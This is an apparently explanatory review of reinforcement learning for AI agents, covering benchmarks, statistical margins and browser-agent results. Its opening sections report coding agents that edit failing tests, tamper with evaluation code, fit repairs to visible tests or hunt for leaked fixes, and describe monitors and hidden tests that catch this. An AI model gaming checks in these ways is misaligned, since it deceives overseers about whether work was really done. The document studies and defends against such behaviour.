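Reward hacking can be as simple as doing the easy half of a task. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), by the maintainers of OpenEnv, an open-source interface for training environments, gives an example. A model had to write code that draws a pelican and a bicycle. A program checked the structure of the drawing and rewarded bicycle-like shapes even when the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. The developers added a judge model that looked at the picture, but the problem remained. The judge's scores gave the model too little useful signal, which can happen when a stricter judge gives every attempt a similarly low score.

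The maintainers also describe a false negative caused by a failure in the scoring system. In a project that trained a model to paint watercolours with code, the scorer sometimes crashed or timed out and returned 0, as if the painting were bad. The developer fixed this by excluding those attempts from the group. Yang and colleagues also remove attempts from training when the judge times out.

Coding agents have more ways to cheat. The US standards agency NIST points out that being able to write and run code opens up many unintended ways to solve a task. An agent can edit a failing test, write a function that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs, or find the original developers' fix and copy it.

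The Qwen Team measured how often its Qwen-Turbo model did such things on training tasks. The team had already removed later changes from the code's history and disabled internet access for tasks that did not need it. An automated review then flagged suspicious behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of these attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the repair to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
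| Searching the code's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the repair around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation code | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | | 60.0% |

Only attempts that retrieved the solution passed clearly more often than average. Attempts with tampering passed less often than average, perhaps partly because agents tamper when a task is hard for them. But a behavior with a below-average pass rate can still account for many rewarded attempts. About 15% of all attempts fitted the repair to visible tests and passed, and these made up a quarter of all rewarded attempts.

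Stronger models search for answers too. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and mostly on the hardest tasks. These are the tasks where a false positive harms training most. However, Gui defines cheating broadly. The most serious category includes listing installed packages, which an honest engineer might do when fixing a packaging bug.

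Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answer. The experiment can't confirm that, because it tested finished models and did not vary their training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) provide more direct evidence. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. All the models they tested did so at a noticeable rate in most settings, including some without coding. Reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially raised the rate.

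The rate of reward hacking also varies widely between finished models. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The lowest rates suggest that developers can make reward hacking uncommon, at least in the situations Gray Swan tested, even though the Qwen Team calls it an inevitable result of sustained training on an imperfect reward.

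### Making the check harder to fool

One remedy is to hide some of the tests. An agent that has fitted its code to the visible tests may fail the hidden ones, which would help explain the low pass rate of such attempts in the Qwen Team's data. Hidden tests that determine the reward can still leak or be incomplete, so it helps to keep another check out of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding models of 7 to 14 billion parameters earn rewards from a deliberately leaky evaluator, while the researchers use a strict one only for auditing. A gap between the two pass rates reveals hacking. Because the strict score never affects the reward, training gives the models no incentive to fool the strict evaluator.

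Another remedy is to check what the software does instead of what the agent says or writes. To evaluate agent-built websites, the Qwen Team uses a judge that opens the site in a browser and tries it out. Judges that read only the source code tended to reward longer code, and the team found the interactive judge less prone to this. Checks of the final state can also be extended, and in Gray Swan's example, a program could also confirm that every file still in use was still there.

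A majority vote among several judges would not fix the problem in the worked example. If three judges err independently at the rates above, a majority wrongly accepts 35% of the confident failures and 3% of the careful ones. Confident claims then earn 0.42 and careful work earns 0.32, so the wrong style still earns more. Requiring all three judges to agree reverses the order, with confident claims earning 0.16 and careful work 0.30. It also produces more false negatives, because one mistaken judge can reject a real success. Judges built from the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which weakens both methods.

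The Qwen Team's results suggest that giving a judge better information can help more than adding votes. The team asked a judge whether the tests in a coding task matched the written instructions, and compared its verdicts with human labels. Raising the number of votes from three to five increased F1 from 75.0% to 78.4%. Keeping three votes but showing the judge some worked examples and the correct repair increased it to 81.2%. The same information slightly lowered F1 on another question, whether the instructions were clear. The judge assessed tasks rather than attempts, but its verdicts still affect the reward, because a task with mismatched tests gives misleading scores to every attempt.

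Auditors can find false positives by reading attempts that the judge accepted. In the worked example, a person who read 20 accepted attempts would find about 4 failures if the agent worked carefully and about 16 if it worked in the confident style. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 rejected attempts and found a few that the judge should have accepted, but that sample couldn't include failures that the judge had wrongly accepted.

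The Qwen Team automated this kind of audit with a monitor that reviews the agent's actions, and combined it with the judge that filters out badly specified tasks. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the agent would seem worse to anyone looking only at the pass rate. These results are the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, but they depend on how reliably the team could recognise hacking.

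Developers can also limit how long an agent trains on a check that it could exploit. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in stages. Mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers came early, and open-ended writing scored by a judge came last. The stages ran from the rewards that were hardest to game to the easiest, so one judge-scored stage, on following instructions, still came early. The model already followed instructions fairly well, and the team saw no serious hacking in that stage. The team acknowledges that some of its conclusions rest on experience rather than controlled comparisons.

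## How are the gains measured, and what can inflate them?

Even when every attempt is graded correctly, a rise in a benchmark score can overstate what an agent has learned. The test may resemble the training too closely, the two scores being compared may come from different conditions, or a small rise may be due to chance.

### The benchmarks

**WebArena** has 812 tasks on working copies of websites that researchers run on their own servers, including an online store, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. The tasks come from 241 templates, and a program checks each result (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, *WebOperator*, 2025). After an audit of all 812 tasks, a revision called *WebArena Verified* repaired faulty checks and unclear instructions, which cut false negatives by about 11% for the one agent tested. *Web$hell* (2026) used only 789 tasks because its team could not download the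 copy of Wikipedia that the others need.

**WebVoyager** has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, such as Amazon and Google Flights. In *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), Akkil, Allaham and colleagues found that more than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed. About 15% ask for facts that a model may know without browsing, such as the 100-metre world record. They published a corrected set of 535 tasks, while Yang and colleagues used another team's corrected set of 595, so scores "on WebVoyager" can come from different tests.

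**Online-Mind2Web** has 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. They take longer than WebVoyager's tasks. A large Qwen model averaged 11.5 steps on them, compared with 8.0 on WebVoyager. Judge models usually score agents' attempts on both benchmarks.

**AppWorld** simulates nine everyday apps with 457 functions that an agent can call. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes a normal test set of 168 tasks and a harder one of 417. The agent must reach the goal without making unintended changes.

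**BFCL multi-turn** is the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which each conversation contains several requests. It has 800 tasks and 129 functions. In some tasks a function or a necessary detail is missing, and in others the functions return very long outputs.

In **tau2-bench**, the agent acts as a customer service worker for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. It talks to a simulated customer and must follow a written policy. *SABER* (2025) reported that the original tau-bench had contradictory airline booking rules and shop tasks that didn't specify which of several credit cards to use. Sierra, which created the benchmark, has since corrected tasks in all three domains. The current version, Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026), has 375 tasks and adds a banking domain, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.

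**MCPMark** tests agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software such as databases and file systems. Programs check the results.

**SWE-bench Verified** has 500 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub and uses hidden tests to score repairs. OpenAI, which released it in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), most often tests that reject correct repairs. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or exact wording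 from some tasks, which shows that the models had seen those tasks in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. It later reported that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on the benchmark's public tasks in eight months. In July 2026 the company withdrew its recommendation because almost 30% of the tests were broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. SWE-bench Verified can still help compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, because both versions have seen the same leaked text. But training could make the model better at recalling that text.

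How new a benchmark is to an agent depends on what the agent practised on. The table uses the ladder from the first section.

| Benchmark | Typical training tasks | Rung of the test |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Other tasks on the same sites | 1 (familiar kind of task) |
| WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web | Tasks on many live websites | 3 (new website), or 1 where sites recur |
| AppWorld | Its own training tasks, or tasks with other tools | 1 to 2, or 4 (new tools) |
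| BFCL multi-turn | Tasks with other functions | 4 |
| tau2-bench | Tool tasks without its policies | 4 and 6 (new constraints) |
| MCPMark | Tasks with other tools | 4, or 5 (new domain) for an agent trained in one domain |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs from other code repositories | 3, or lower if the model has seen the fix |

### Tests that are less new than they look

A template is a sentence with blanks, such as "Find the cheapest [product] with at least [number] stars". WebArena has an average of 3.4 tasks per template. If a developer sets aside a random fifth of the tasks for testing, then for a test task from a three-task template, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains another task from the same template. The agent can then learn the route that the template requires and fill in new values. Holding out whole templates prevents this.

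Holding out individual tasks isn't enough to show that an agent generalises to new kinds of task. In *Environment Maps*, Feng, Sharma and Maamari (2026) did not train a Claude agent further but gave it structured notes made from recordings of people doing 179 WebArena tasks. Success rose from 19.6% to 33.0% on those tasks and from 12.6% to 26.9% on the other 633. The gain was just as large on the unrecorded tasks, but some of them may share a template with a recorded task, and the split does not separate these from tasks whose template was never recorded.

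Training and benchmark tasks can also share websites. Yang and colleagues removed training tasks that overlapped with their benchmarks, but they don't describe removing the benchmarks' websites. Their warm-start demonstrations covered 70 sites and came from a collection that concentrates on popular ones. Since Online-Mind2Web also uses popular sites, some of its tasks are probably at rung 1 for this agent. Reporting results separately for familiar and unfamiliar sites would show how much of the gain carried over to new ones.

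### Unequal comparisons

A large gain can come from a weak starting score. Suppose a model could complete 45% of tasks, but in a third of its attempts it writes tool calls in a format the harness cannot read, so it scores 30%. Training that fixes only the format raises the score to 45%, although the model plans no better.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a few instructions to BFCL's standard prompt raised a 4-billion-parameter model's multi-turn score by at least as much as reinforcement learning typically adds. A fair baseline is therefore the untrained model with a good prompt. Gains from the warm start, which trains the model on demonstrations, also have to be counted separately. On Online-Mind2Web, Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 32% of tasks before any training,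 47% after the warm start and 67% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning contributed 20 of the 35 points gained.

Live websites also change between one paper's test and the next. Teams that use WebVoyager have to replace its expired dates. One team added eight months to each date, while many others don't explain what they did. The choice can affect the results because a later date can take more clicks to reach in a calendar. Location can matter too, since visitors in Europe may have to dismiss a cookie notice and the sports site ESPN has different layouts in different countries. Many sites also block automated visitors. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and found that 51 failed because of access or other environment problems. An agent can therefore score higher just because it ran in a week with fewer of these problems, or through a browser service that solves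 the puzzles sites use to keep bots out.

Akkil and colleagues measured a 68.6% success rate for OpenAI's Operator on their corrected WebVoyager, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported. The gap reflects changes in the test as well as in the websites, because the corrected version leaves out easy questions and fails any attempt that does not finish on the named website. Several members of Akkil's team work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent.

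The harness can affect scores as much as training does. Dihan and colleagues list WebArena results for GPT-4o that range from 19.2% to 54.6% with different harnesses. Their own harness scored 24.4% with a budget of 5 search steps and 54.6% with 20. Smaller design choices also affect scores. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that BFCL multi-turn scores were 6–8% higher when the harness presented earlier turns as separate messages instead of one block of text.

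A table comparing agents can hide such differences. Yang and colleagues limited their agent to 30 steps and compared it with several open agents that had 100. This put their own agent at a disadvantage, but many of the other agents' scores came from earlier papers, and the websites may have changed since those tests. Judges also differ, and each makes its own errors. The cleanest comparison tests the same model before and after training, with both tests run at about the same time and everything else unchanged.

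### How much of a difference is luck?

Even a perfectly fair test uses a limited sample of tasks. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

This gives a margin of 5.3 points for a success rate of 67% on 300 tasks, and 5.6 points for 47%. If the two runs are treated as independent, the margin for their difference is √(5.3² + 5.6²), or about 8 points. The gain from reinforcement learning on Online-Mind2Web was therefore 20 points, give or take 8, which is far more than noise would explain.

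Differences between training methods are often much smaller. Yang and colleagues' agent scored 67.0% when the step limit rose during training and 65.4% when it was fixed at 30. That 1.6-point difference also has a margin of about 8 points, so it is no evidence that the rising limit helps. The evidence is better on WebVoyager, where the difference was 7.4 points and the margin about 5. But the rising limit's advantage over a fixed limit of 15 steps was within the margin on all three benchmarks the team used.

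Comparing two agents task by task can narrow the margin of error, because both face the same easy and hard tasks. Suppose that, out of 300 tasks, one agent alone solves 25 and the other alone solves 20, and they get the same result on the rest. The difference is 1.7 points, and the margin of error is 4.4 points, compared with about 8 without task-by-task comparison. The difference is still too small to show that either agent is better.

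Templates widen the margin of error, because tasks from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. In the *Environment Maps* experiment, the agent with notes solved 28.2% of WebArena's 812 tasks. The margin is 3.1 points if the tasks are independent, and about 5.7 if every template succeeds or fails as a whole, which would leave only 241 independent results. The real margin is somewhere between. Small benchmarks have wide margins even without shared templates. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation code, lists GPT-5 at 58.0% on tau2-bench's airline tasks with a standard error of 7.1 points, which means a margin of about 14 points.

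These margins cover only the choice of tasks and the luck of particular attempts, not the randomness in training. The same method produces a different agent when trained with a different seed, a number that controls random choices such as the order of tasks. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent to use machine-learning tools, with three seeds and only an outcome reward. Success was 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% on familiar kinds of task, and 44%, 42% and 43% on tasks outside the training distribution. The standard deviation was 1.0 point in both cases. These scores come from the final version of the agent in each run. Picking the version that did best on the test would have inflated them.

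Studies of search agents found similar variation. *DAGent* (2026) reports a standard deviation below 1.6 points over three seeds for its own 8-billion-parameter web research agents. *SD-Search* (2026) reports 0.8 points over five seeds for 3-billion-parameter agents, slightly more than for a model trained by imitation.

With a standard deviation of 1.6 points per run, two runs of an identical method would often differ by 2 points and occasionally by more than 4. Including this variation in the Online-Mind2Web calculation widens the margin of error only from about 8 points to 9, so the 20-point gain is still clear. But three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and a measured value of 1.0 is statistically compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6. The *MLToolBench* runs also shared one warm start, so they don't show how much a different warm start would change the result.

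Rerunning the evaluation without retraining also changes the score. Liu, Qian and colleagues tested five models on BFCL with ten seeds each and found deviations of up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks, where an early difference can change the rest of the conversation. They note that papers on tool calling typically report a single run.

### Succeeding every time

A customer service agent that books the right flight in 70% of attempts isn't dependable. If the attempts are independent, it will succeed four times in a row only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Researchers write the chance that all k attempts succeed as pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds as pass@k. Pass@k measures whether an agent can do the task at all.

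Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^4 scores, where pass^4 is the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed. An agent with a 70% chance on every task has a pass^4 of 24%. If it instead always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^4 is 70%. Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o solved about 61% of tau-bench's shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all of eight attempts. If it had the same chance on every task, the eight-attempt figure would have been 2%.

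Measuring pass^k requires repeated attempts at each task. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has an estimated pass^4 of 15 ÷ 70, or 21%.

Equal gains in average success can mean very different gains in reliability. Suppose training raises the success rate on half the tasks from 60% to 100% and doesn't change the rest. The average rises by 20 points, and pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed, rises by 44. If training instead raises the success rate on half the tasks from 0% to 40%, the average also rises by 20 points, but pass^4 rises by only about 1.

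## How much does it improve agents that use a web browser?

In recent studies, reinforcement learning raised browser agents' success rates by 4.5 to 26 percentage points, measured from the end of the warm start. The largest gains came from tests on the same websites that the agent practised on.

### Practice on copies of websites

Early work used WebArena's self-hosted sites, where an agent can delete a post or cancel an order without affecting anyone. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained three open models on these sites. They had only about 1,000 instructions with demonstrations, so they generated more tasks during training. After each phase, a language model wrote variations on the tasks the agent had just failed, and another model estimated the agent's chance of completing each new task. The team kept tasks with estimates between 5% and 75%, then removed impossible ones by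 hand.

The new tasks had no programs to check the results, so an 8-billion-parameter judge model scored the attempts. It matched human labels on 79% of 100 attempts, compared with 71% for GPT-4. To keep the agent from forgetting earlier tasks, Qi and colleagues penalised drift from the previous phase's model and included some of the agent's past successes in the training data. Without these successes, performance worsened over time.

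*WebAgent-R1* (2025) uses a simpler method. It trains the agent on a fixed set of 647 tasks with a version of GRPO, and WebArena's checking programs score the attempts. It uses no judge model or stored attempts. Both teams tested their agents on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a human-checked subset of WebArena.

| Study | Model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
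| Qi and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| Qi and colleagues | GLM-4, 9 billion | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |
| *WebAgent-R1* | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| *WebAgent-R1* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

With 165 tasks, the margin of error for a difference between two agents is about 10 points. All five gains from reinforcement learning exceed it, and the 70-billion-parameter model gained the most, so the method doesn't only help small models. The two 8-billion-parameter agents are too close to rank. In the WebRL paper, Qi and colleagues credit much of their success to the generated tasks, because an older method that practised on a fixed set reached only 30.3%. But the later 8-billion-parameter agent did about as well as WebRL's with a fixed set, so generated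 tasks don't seem to be necessary, at least with a different algorithm.

Reinforcement learning also changed how the agents failed. Agents trained only by imitation often got stuck repeating one action, such as scrolling down a table. The WebRL agent did this much less and recovered better from dead ends. When its search for a pharmacy "within a 20-minute walking distance" of a university found nothing, the agent dropped the distance and searched again.

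The gains were uneven across sites. The 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on the code-hosting site but fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum. The drop on the forum was from eight successes to five out of 19, so it may be due to chance.

These results show rung 1 transfer, the least demanding kind. The 647 training tasks are the rest of WebArena's 812 tasks and use the same five sites as the test tasks. Many test tasks probably share a template with a training task. An 8-billion-parameter model that had practised on these sites scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, a far more capable general model of the time, which got 39.4% on the same test without that practice.

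Each attempt in *WebAgent-R1* runs in its own browser, but *WEBSERV* (2025) points out that several agents can share one self-hosted web server. If one agent edits a page while another is reading it, the second may fail even if it acted correctly. This adds noise to the rewards and can make training unstable.

### Practice in a simulated web

Training agents on live websites is slow, and an agent experimenting in an online store might make a real purchase. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the website with a language model that predicts how a site will respond.

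The simulator is GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on recorded browsing. It receives a text outline of the current page and the agent's action. Since most actions change only part of a page, the simulator first describes what changes, such as a menu opening, and then applies the change to the outline. The agent reads the result and chooses its next action. After at most five steps, a model judges whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 0 or 1. Many attempts begin on pages from the middle of a recorded task, so five steps can be enough to finish.

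The five-step limit keeps the simulator's errors from accumulating. Its descriptions matched the real change 97% of the time when the agent stayed on the same page. About 36% of actions loaded a new page, and 12% of those predictions were completely wrong. These figures suggest an error on about 6% of steps. If errors are independent, 72% of five-step attempts would contain no errors, compared with only about 52% of ten-step attempts. In the experiments, attempts of four or five steps worked best.

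The agent started as an 8-billion-parameter model called NNetNav, which had already learned from demonstrations. The table compares the resulting agent with others of about the same size. The WebVoyager figures are averages over the 13 live sites that the team could still reach.

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the supervised starting point | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| Go-Browse, supervised on other demonstrations | 22.3% | 29.4% |
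| Offline reinforcement learning with WebRL's method | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Simulator used only to choose actions during the test | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 35.4% |

DynaWeb scored 4 to 5 points higher than the offline baseline, in which the agent first collected attempts on websites and then learned from them. DynaWeb did not visit any real sites during reinforcement learning.

This gain depended on both recorded expert demonstrations and a fine-tuned simulator. Ding and colleagues replaced half of the simulated attempts with demonstrations, and agents trained purely in simulation tended to do worse than the supervised starting point. When the researchers used GPT-oss-120b without fine-tuning as the simulator and kept everything else the same, the agent reached only 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on WebVoyager, so fine-tuning the simulator added about 10 points on WebArena and 7 on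 WebVoyager.

Some of the WebArena comparisons are less reliable. The paper describes tests on all 812 tasks, but its site-by-site scores for GPT-4o are identical to those that Qi and colleagues reported for the 165-task subset. The results seem to mix two test sets, so DynaWeb's doubling of NNetNav's score is better evidence than its rank among all the baselines. For the same reason, DynaWeb's 31.0% doesn't show that it is worse than the WebRL agent that scored 42.4% on the subset.

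### Practice on live websites

*WebGym* (2026) provides a large collection of tasks on real websites and a simple way to train agents on them. The agent sees screenshots and clicks at coordinates. Training discards failed attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on the collection's test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%.

Yang and colleagues drew on this collection for OpenWebRL, one of the most detailed public accounts of reinforcement learning on live sites. Their agent sees the current screenshot, the page's address, the open tabs and a short message about the result of its last action. The message might report that a field contains "New York, NY" instead of the text the agent typed. The agent has 13 actions and can take several in one turn, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. It keeps all its earlier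 reasoning but only the latest screenshot, because 30 screenshots could overflow even a large context.

The main model has 4 billion parameters. For the warm start, a 235-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family attempted each candidate task four times, and GPT-4.1 identified the successful attempts. The team kept the shortest one for each task and limited the number of tasks per website, which left 412 demonstrations. For reinforcement learning, the team reduced 292,000 candidate tasks to about 2,200 by removing near-duplicates, unstable websites and tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks. Training took about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, a small amount by the standards of AI companies.

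The tests were WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, which has 150 shopping tasks with several requirements each.

| Agent, with a limit of 30 steps | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| after the warm start | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| after reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
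| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 61.3% | 38.7% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| after the warm start | 66.2% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| after reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 67.0% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| 235 billion parameters, untrained | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

For the smaller model, reinforcement learning contributed 16.4 of the 29.1 points gained. That is well beyond chance, since the margin of error on a difference in the three-benchmark average is about 5 points. The small agent also outscored the much larger model that had supplied its demonstrations, which it had not done with imitation alone. However, the 8-billion-parameter agent gained less, starting almost 9 points ahead of the smaller one and finishing level with it.

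Yang and colleagues also tried training only on the agent's own successes, as in *WebGym*. The success rate of this imitation baseline fell below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose above 50%. For this comparison, they didn't use the commercial browser service behind their official scores, and they excluded tasks that failed because of a blocked page or lost connection. The baseline also lacked the filter for uniform groups. The drop therefore doesn't contradict the gain in *WebGym*, but it suggests that learning from failed attempts matters.

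### What the warm start made possible

Reinforcement learning depended on the 412 demonstrations more than the overall figures suggest. On the hardest Online-Mind2Web tasks, it raised success by 22.3 points when training began from the warm start, but by only 2.3 points when training began from the original model. Without a warm start, most of the improvement came on easy and medium tasks. This fits how GRPO works, since a task provides no signal until at least one attempt succeeds.

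In *WebAgent-R1*, skipping the warm start was worse still, and the 3-billion-parameter model ended up slightly below its initial success rate of 6.1%. It often left out required parts of an action, so it rarely earned a reward. If all tasks were equally hard, a model with a 6.1% success rate would succeed at least once in about 27% of groups of five attempts. The untrained OpenWebRL model started at 32% on Online-Mind2Web, which would give at least one success in about 85% of groups.

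Yang and colleagues also tried a warm start with 1,900 demonstrations instead of about 400. The agent started out fairly strong, but its improvement soon levelled off and it finished lower. They suggest that heavy imitation leaves an agent less able to adapt, though the larger set was also less carefully selected, so its quality may also explain the result. *WebAgent-R1* reports a similar pattern with demonstrations that contained long written reasoning. These demonstrations raised the score after imitation from 20.0% to 24.5%, but reinforcement learning then raised it only to 30.3%, compared with 33.9% from ordinary demonstrations. The final difference is well within the margin of error for 165 tasks.

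### Shorter attempts and longer memory

During reinforcement learning, the OpenWebRL agent succeeded more often, and its average attempt shortened from 14.0 steps to 8.9. Part of the shortening is probably a result of the higher success rate, because an agent that can't find an answer may continue until it reaches the limit. In WebShop, attempts also became shorter, but full success didn't increase.

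The agent wrote more in each step, mostly where it had something to work out. The share of steps in which it summarised what it had already tried rose from 14.5% to 21.4%, and the share in which it diagnosed an obstacle, such as a page blocking automated visitors, rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. These shares come from searches for typical phrases, so they are only a rough guide to how the agent reasons. Its average attempt still shrank from 10,900 tokens to 7,900.

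Yang and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time to test which parts mattered. The agents in the table had a 15-step limit during training unless marked otherwise.

| Variant | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Two latest screenshots instead of one | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% | 62.9% |
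| No messages about the effect of actions | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 59.5% |
| No past reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 50.5% |

When its past reasoning was removed, the agent averaged 50.5% after reinforcement learning, slightly less than the standard design had scored after the warm start alone. The reasoning seems to serve as the agent's notes on which listings it has rejected and which requirements it still has to check. Without those notes, it has to plan again on every page.

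The messages about actions also clearly helped, since a screenshot may not show that a click missed or that a page has stopped scrolling. A second screenshot brought no measurable benefit and increased training compute from about 240 GPU hours to 400. The 10-step limit lowered the average by 3 points, which is within the margin of error, but the losses came on the two benchmarks with longer tasks, as one would expect. The main agent, whose limit later rose to 30 steps, averaged 68.4%.

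Training on each batch of attempts twice worked better than training on it once. With three passes, the training reward stayed high, but success in evaluation peaked early and then fell, so the training reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

### How new were the test websites?

Yang and colleagues kept the test tasks out of training, but the agent had probably practised on some of the test websites. The clearest sign is the name of its demonstration set, PAE-WebVoyager, which suggests tasks written for WebVoyager's 15 sites, though the set also covers many other sites.

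The gains therefore mix rung 1, new tasks on familiar websites, with rung 3, new websites behind the same interface. Reinforcement learning removed 35% of the remaining failures on WebVoyager, 38% on Online-Mind2Web's 136 sites and 30% on DeepShop. If the agent had mainly memorised the layout of particular sites, we might expect the largest reduction on WebVoyager, which has few sites and the closest link to the demonstrations. The similar reductions suggest that it learned a general browsing skill, such as checking whether a filter has taken effect. This is only indirect evidence, because the benchmarks differ in other ways.

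All of these tests also used the same harness and tools as training, so they don't measure how the agent would perform with a different interface.

### Compared with imitation on far more data

Some open browser agents learn only from demonstrations. Microsoft's Fara-7B learned from more than 123,000 tasks, and MolmoWeb, from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from more than 278,000. According to figures Yang and colleagues collected from earlier papers, Fara-7B averages 44.6% on the same three benchmarks, while MolmoWeb averages 47.4% with 4 billion parameters and 51.9% with 8 billion. OpenWebRL's 4-billion-parameter agent averages 68.4%.

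OpenWebRL's advantage depends on the benchmark. On WebVoyager, the larger MolmoWeb scores 78.2%, ahead of OpenWebRL's 74.1%. On Online-Mind2Web, MolmoWeb scores 35.3% and OpenWebRL scores 67.0%. Tasks on Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop take more steps, so an agent that has learned only from smooth demonstrations should struggle most on them.

The step limits favoured the imitation agents, since Fara-7B and the smaller MolmoWeb had 100 steps and OpenWebRL had 30. Extra steps can help a great deal. In the same comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 51.4% with 30 steps and 61.9% with 100.

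The harness may have favoured OpenWebRL. MolmoWeb keeps a record of its past actions but not the full reasoning behind them, and OpenWebRL without its past reasoning scored about the same as MolmoWeb. After only 412 demonstrations, OpenWebRL already averaged 52.0%, level with the larger MolmoWeb. Either the model learned an extraordinary amount from those demonstrations, or the underlying model and the harness account for much of that score. The comparison shows that a modest amount of reinforcement learning can produce a better agent than these large demonstration sets have so far. Researchers would have to train the same model in the same harness with each method to show that reinforcement learning is the better use of data.

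### Agents that operate a whole computer

Developers use the same method to train agents that control a desktop or phone, often partly on browser tasks. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance model that is much larger than most models in open studies, with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time.

ByteDance trained the model in repeated cycles. In each cycle, the current version attempted tasks, and its successes became demonstrations for the next round of supervised training, which was followed by more reinforcement learning. Weaker attempts went into an earlier, broader stage of training. People also corrected the model while it worked, which provided demonstrations for situations it actually encountered.

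The practice tasks include browser games, general tasks on 690 websites and research questions that take several pages to answer. A program scores the games, and a judge model compares answers to the research questions with a reference. General web tasks have no reference answer, so the model itself judges the attempts after extra training for that role. Its input is the text of the attempt and the last five screenshots.

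Training on everything at once was unstable and expensive, so the team trained separate specialists from the same starting model and averaged their parameters:

θ(merged) = Σ αₖ θₖ, where the weights αₖ add up to 1

The merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each area, without further training.

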